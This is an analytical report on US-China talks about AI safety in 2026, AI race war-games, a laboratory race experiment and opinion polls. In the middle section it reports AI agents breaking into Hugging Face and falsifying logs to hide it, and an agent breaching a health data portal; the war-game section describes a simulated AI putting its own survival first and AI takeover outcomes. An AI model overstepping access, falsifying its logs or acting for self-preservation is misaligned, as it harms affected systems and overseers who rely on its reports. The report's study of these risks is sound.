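Only Kazakhstan appears on both membership lists, but this is weaker evidence of a split than it seems. If 24 of the 191 UN members other than the United States and China had joined the American group at random, and 28 the Chinese one, about 3.5 would be in both on average (24 × 28 / 191), and the overlap would be one or none roughly one time in ten. Most of Washington's early partners were also its allies long before either group existed.

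The clearest bloc is in chips, where a few countries control the machines and factories, and governments can stop shipments. Even so, its members have cooperated more reliably in keeping equipment from China than in guaranteeing supplies to one another. The blocs are looser in AI models, because people can run a Chinese model on a Saudi server or a Japanese laptop without anyone's permission. Fusion research crosses the blocs, as European physicists work with Russians and Americans at ITER and are also planning experiments in Hefei, China.

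The American bloc has so far agreed to share little compared with what the United States promised Britain in the 1943 Quebec Agreement. For a few years, that agreement gave Britain written rights to some American research and a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. The British institute that tested Anthropic's restricted model this year could do so because the company gave it access. The Pax Silica declaration gives no member the right to see an American frontier model, or to keep using one if Washington objects.

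## Talks between Washington and Beijing on AI

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at their third summit of the year, and American officials say they agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. The statement they made with Putin later that day did not mention AI. Neither government has offered the other any AI technology.

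### Geneva, 2024

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a way to manage a security risk. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side and saw AI more as an area, like climate change, where cooperation could steady the wider relationship. Talks meant to do that are likely to suffer when the relationship worsens. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

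In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The aisafetychina newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It doesn't cover AI that informs the decision, for example by sorting warnings of an incoming attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on detailed red lines and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

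### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new joint boards for trade and investment, but not AI. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), both from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, do not mention AI either. The briefing lists eight areas for closer contact, from military relations to tourism.

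The two governments announced the AI talks separately, and only the American side said what they were for. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 14 May that the two countries would set up a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). Five days later, a Chinese spokesman confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

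Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society gives a more specific reason in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. She says Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's restricted Mythos model as hype, then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. If she is right, American withholding helped persuade China to talk. China may also really want help with defence, which a safety protocol would not provide.

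Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Sixteen weeks later, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still described the May 2024 meeting as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, shortly before Xi's state visit, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. Both governments announced the alert system within a week.

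Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two commitments. Because the two published versions match closely, the September agreement is the firmest result on AI from any of the three summits.

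Other claims come from only one government. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. In China's account of the talks, Trump called for stronger cooperation on AI. But hours before the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*.

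According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments plan to speed up that work.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that to set up a channel for AI incidents, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over the internet, breaking into websites in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says that both leaders should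 quickly learn of any incident involving nuclear command.

Such accidents have already happened. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide the break-in. Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Since an ally waited three months for this news, a rival can't count on hearing about an accident within hours.

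Governments also have reasons to keep quiet about an accident, since reporting it is embarrassing and reveals what their AI can do. They have the most reason to report when the rival would probably notice the intrusion anyway and might mistake it for an attack. The channel should therefore work best for accidents that cross the border, and worst for a model that misbehaves inside a company's own laboratory.

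On the day of the Shenzhen summit, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle how the channel would work. By early December there was no public sign that anyone had used it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ most. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xinhua mentions neither military decisions nor guardrails.

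The American version comes from spoken remarks. The White House had not published its own account when Bloomberg reported on the talks in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but he gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The more modest phrase in the title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Trump's quoted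 remarks.

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways in a single sentence. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" that Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons.

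A near miss earlier this year shows that human involvement alone does not make military use of AI safe. NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), drawing on a CNN investigation, describes an American analyst who used a chatbot to review intelligence on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting report wrongly suggested that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. People were involved at every stage, but aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials checked the underlying information and called off the operation.

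| Summit | Both governments | American side only | Chinese side only | In place by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on AI | A protocol against misuse by non-state groups | Nothing more specific | No protocol announced |
| Washington, September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreement to say "super intelligence" | Trump's call for stronger cooperation on AI | No public sign of a working channel |
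| Shenzhen, November | Some form of cooperation on AI risks | A human in major military operations, and "joint guardrails" | AI always under human control | No details announced |

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Two days after the Shenzhen summit, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person deciding to. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

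Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. This position is easier to reconcile with the UN decision while the rules might still be voluntary. China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify.

The UN text could still help the United States and China. Its drafters will have to decide how much a person must know and do before a machine attacks, which Bessent's remarks leave open. The two governments could adopt the drafters' standard between themselves even if the wider agreement turned out weak.

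### Warnings for a rival, but no chips

On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but the summit went ahead and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety.

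Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), helps explain how the two policies fit together. If a warning system for accidents is worth 3 to each country, the gap between their gains is zero and U is 3 for both, however much each minds the other's gains. If selling advanced chips would be worth 2 to the United States and 8 to China, U for the United States is 2 − 6k, which is negative when k is above one third. A government can therefore sensibly want the warning system and refuse the sale.

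There is a precedent from the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. Western governments continued to restrict exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

Bessent made the same distinction after Shenzhen. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also recommends starting with narrowly defined technical risks and handling any talks on export controls separately.

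AI talks are hard to keep separate from trade talks in practice, partly because the same officials handle both. Fudan University's centre for AI governance in Shanghai, citing Reuters, wrote in the spring that trade negotiators were now the main coordinators of AI issues. It expected the dialogue to move towards export controls. Trade teams meet often, which makes them a reliable channel, but they are also the officials most used to exchanging concessions.

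The two governments may also disagree about what they have promised. In May they both endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts and concludes that they meant different things by it. Wang Yi's version includes respect for each other's "right to development". Chinese officials could therefore see new chip controls as a breach, while American officials see them as ordinary competition.

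Separation is hardest for misuse by non-state groups. The Wire China listed it with unexpected AI behaviour and autonomous weapons as the three topics that American media had reported for the May agenda. The incident channel now addresses unexpected behaviour, and Bessent's understanding touches on autonomous weapons, but neither government has announced a protocol on misuse. Because criminals can also download open-weight models, a strict protocol might require Beijing to restrict the Chinese models that bring it influence abroad, whereas warning of an accident requires no such restriction.

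### Unofficial dialogues

Scholars and former officials from the two countries also meet without committing their governments. At one such dialogue in October 2025, the delegations agreed on a text about the digital economy and AI, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2025). They wrote that AI creates "systemic risks that no single country can address alone". They also endorsed expert negotiations on tariffs, rare earths and American trade blacklists, so even these unofficial talks did not separate AI from trade.

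Some ideas from these circles have since become policy. In May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrower steps, including exchanges on AI safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan also wanted incident reporting, and warned that China would not be "folded passively" into rules defined by the United States. Four months later, the governments agreed on an incident channel. The scholars may not have caused this, since the formal proposal came from Bessent and the summer's accidents had given both governments their own reasons to want a channel. Still, unofficial meetings are a good place to work out definitions, because participants can suggest a threshold for reporting without binding anyone to it.

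### The absence of fusion

Neither government's main account of the Beijing summit mentions fusion, nor do China's list of September outcomes, its account of Shenzhen, or the Korea Times' summary of the American fact sheet for September. The subject may have come up privately. The most closely related item in the published texts is a Chinese promise in May to address American concerns about supplies of rare earths, including yttrium, which is used in the superconducting tape for fusion magnets.

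Reagan and Gorbachev, by contrast, included fusion in their 1985 joint statement. The difference is probably that rivals now talk to avoid shared dangers. An AI accident in one country can damage the other, so both gain from talking even when they want nothing else from each other. Fusion poses no such danger, so a government has to want the joint research itself, and Washington has been pulling back from that research.

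### How much weight the talks can bear

Sceptics can point out that neither government has defined an "incident", a "major" operation or a "guardrail". Nobody outside an army can see whether an officer weighed a decision or simply clicked to approve it, and none of the published accounts includes a way to check. The accounts also omit joint work on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues considered one of the safest kinds of cooperation between rivals.

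A channel can also fail because one side won't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but Trump has two years left in office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for tighter chip controls when the new Congress meets in January. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said summits were unlikely to change the relationship substantively. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be close to the most the relationship can allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

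Supporters answer that routine contact is useful even when summits produce little. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who already know each other can ask whether an intrusion was an accident before their superiors assume it was an attack.

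The trade board gives some idea of how quickly such bodies become useful. The presidents chartered it in May and it was operating by September, but the first accounts of Shenzhen gave no starting date for the tariff cuts it had negotiated. It also covers only non-sensitive goods, so it could not address the chip rules. The AI channel has a simpler job than cutting tariffs, and the case for it is strong if the two sides staff it, but the channel its supporters describe does not exist yet.

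Trump and Xi are due to meet again later in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce runs out on 10 January. Naming the people who will answer the AI channel and the kinds of accident they must report would do more there to prevent a misunderstanding than another promise of guardrails.

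## Simulated races and opinion surveys

The American and Chinese governments held no official talks on AI in the year to autumn 2025. During that year RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran exercises to rehearse for an AI crisis. Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, that is about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds. Such exercises, along with laboratory games and opinion polls, can test some of the assumptions that formal race models make about people with a rival close behind them.

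### Advising the president

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND scenario called Two Moonshots. The players advise the US president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have already done so and asks the government for support.

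The players split much as the formal models predict. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared the technology wanted to speed up American companies or hold China back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up part of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country to gain a real advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the equations of Abraham and colleagues, the players disagreed about the size of the prize, A − B, and the danger, c. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

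The players also looked for ways to give American laboratories sensitive or even classified data. So news of a rival's programme prompted some sharing, but only between Washington and American companies.

All the players are on the American side, and the exercise stops once they make their recommendations, so no run could end in a treaty or a war. The players also could not find out who was right about the first-mover advantage. They wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether such an advantage would last.

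### Games that begin with a theft

The AI Futures Project, whose worked example Gan used, runs a game in which someone does play China. The project's *About Us* page describes more than 30 four-hour runs, each with 8 to 14 players. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, four months from now. In its opening scenario, an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any person, and China has stolen the AI's weights and is running its own copy.

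Most runs end with superintelligence. Players launch cyberattacks every time, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a world war.

The theft, the speed of AI progress and much of the danger are inputs to the game, and the players choose only how to respond to them. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, and the AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, the project's own scenario. Dice decided the AI's values, and Adler's roll produced a character that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. More than a dozen earlier runs of the game also helped shape *AI 2027*, so the scenario and the game can't independently confirm each other.

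The runs that change one of these inputs are more informative. In one, the American president took the danger of AI very seriously and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In another, China had the cautious and competent government, which found both an AI takeover and American dominance unacceptable, and the AIs won easily. A player in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and was likely to win the race, so China would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, but a cautious China had nothing to offer an American leader who didn't mind the risk.

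This fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which a laggard that is far behind can't make the leader bargain. But there were only two games, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, thought China could have played more boldly. In the second game, missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on for deterrence. As a side effect, Taiwan became even more valuable, because each month of its chip production was now larger relative to the world's remaining stock of chips.

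The AI Futures Project has based a policy on this work. In its *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in July that this is a proposal, not a prediction.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running of the three. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and two colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and typically has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and the companies developing AI.

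In the games, a race between the companies generally develops. The companies stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally, which gives governments a reason to want checks that don't rely on a company's word. Governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a decisive AI, and the developers have grown more worried about this over time. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, a team too far behind to catch up gives up. Based on the games, a government might attack instead, an option the model doesn't include.

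| Exercise | Runs | Agreement | Theft | Sabotage and war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots (RAND) | 6 | Some players recommended one with China | Not part of the scenario | The exercise ends too early for either |
| AI Futures Project | More than 30 | A pause led by the United States worked in one variant | Built into the opening | Cyberattacks always, invasion of Taiwan sometimes, world war in a few |
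| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Teams often reach agreements but struggle to keep them | One of the most common moves | Governments that fall behind sometimes use force |

"Sometimes" and "a few" can't be turned into percentages, and percentages wouldn't mean much anyway, since moving the starting date or removing the theft would probably change them. The games are better evidence of what informed people try under pressure. Attacks on a rival's computers recur among different players and under different rules.

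### A race in the laboratory

Role-playing games change too many things at once to show what makes a player reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) simplified the race so that they could vary one thing. They analysed the choices of 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or drawing the race. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

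The groups differed only in the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. In a ten-round race with a 60% maximum, someone who always chose Unsafe would move 15 steps and face a 60% chance of a setback. Someone who chose it half the time would move 12.5 steps and face a 30% chance.

The data didn't support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Players' general taste for risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

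The two researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence, because a long enough search will usually find something. The most reliable one was imitation. If a player had just chosen Safe in a level race, seeing the rival choose Unsafe multiplied the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next by about 1.8.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048, against a cut-off of 0.05), and it isn't significant if the analysis ignores what the player did in the first round. If the player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the two coefficients, −0.296 and 0.466, add up to 0.17, so a bigger lead slightly raised the estimated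 odds of another Unsafe choice, which fear of falling behind doesn't explain.

The experiment tentatively supports Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that weaker teams take more risks when each team knows only its own strength. The imitation result supports the assumption behind Fudenberg and Koh's models that rivals respond to what they see each other do. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after the rival had played Safe, so visible restraint can spread too. But Fudenberg and Koh's models also predict that enough danger stops the racing, and raising the danger from 60% to 90% in the experiment changed nothing. One reason may be that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most race models are about a disaster that hurts everyone.

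Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. It reproduces the broad differences between the groups. But it fits best when a strategy's success has very little effect on whether it spreads and players often change strategy at random, so much of the players' behavior was probably noise.

### What American voters want

Public opinion about who is ahead differs sharply from the test scores. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults from 22 to 28 June. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% weren't sure. American models had the higher test scores at the time.

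Pew found that Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think China is ahead in AI (43% against 30%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). Women differ from men in the same way. This suggests that fear of being behind does not drive public support for racing. However, these are averages for large groups, and party loyalty may explain more of the difference than beliefs about AI do.

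In all, 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% called it somewhat important and 22% not too important or not important at all. These results can be described as 77% thinking leadership matters or as fewer than half thinking it matters a lot. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, which uses the organisation's own panel, chooses the stronger description.

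Pew's question about leadership doesn't name China or mention any trade-off. Change Research, a polling firm that works with Democratic campaigns, asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off from 3 to 7 April 2026. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of them preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Even with the question worded that way, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. His article gives no percentages for these results, so it doesn't show how many people changed their answer once China came up. A better test would mention China to only half the sample.

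A year earlier, in March 2025, the same firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and most also preferred the rules. But a majority in that survey wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's AI development. Voters can hold both views, and they have to rank them only when a pollster makes them choose.

Other polls by interested groups have had similar results. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants limits on AI. Guardrails and copyright protection drew more support than the idea that America must lead China in technology.

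Change Research was asking about e in the 2013 model, the harm a player sees in a rival's victory. The answers suggest that many American voters see less harm than their leaders do. President Trump has said that the United States "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", and he, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could give China the lead. They haven't been persuaded by majorities for stricter rules in two successive years, and a third of Pew's respondents didn't know who was ahead. An attitude that weak may not decide many votes, which leaves leaders largely free to disregard it.

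### Chinese respondents and AI researchers

In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39% of Americans. But Ipsos surveys people in China online, and its sample there is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question also doesn't measure support for racing the United States.

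Political questions are harder still. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick measured how far people in China hide their views from pollsters. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party. The researchers then used a list experiment, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. One random group's list includes an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' averages shows what share of people agree with it, without revealing any individual's answer. In the list experiment, support fell to between 50% and 70%. A direct question about whether China should slow down its AI work would face the same problem, since the government has made AI a national priority.

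In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, but broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey predates reasoning models and the cyberattacks of 2026, so opinions may well have changed since.

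### Working with China, and fusion

Poll results on cooperation depend heavily on the alternative offered. The centrist think tank Third Way asked Americans whether their government should work with China where the two countries' interests align or try to stop China at every turn. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* reports that 69% chose cooperation, more than double the share three years earlier. Few people would choose to block a country at every turn, so the wording probably inflated support for cooperation. The increase is more informative if the wording stayed much the same.

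A May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants tighter limits on trade with China, seems to show the opposite. In it, 70% agreed that the Communist Party controls both China's companies and its military, so anything that helps one can also help the other. Agreement ranged from 79% in the oldest generation to 58% in Generation Z. In Grieco's terms, most respondents have a high k for anything sold to a Chinese company. Someone could consistently give both answers, and would then support Washington's present mix of accident warnings and chip controls.

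None of these questions about racing or slowing down mentions fusion, so they don't show whether voters would support sharing fusion research. Third Way's poll comes closest, because it was part of the group's work on competition with China in clean energy. Respondents cared most about jobs, supply chains and protecting intellectual property. Those concerns could lead them to oppose sharing reactor designs, even if they supported joint research on the physics.
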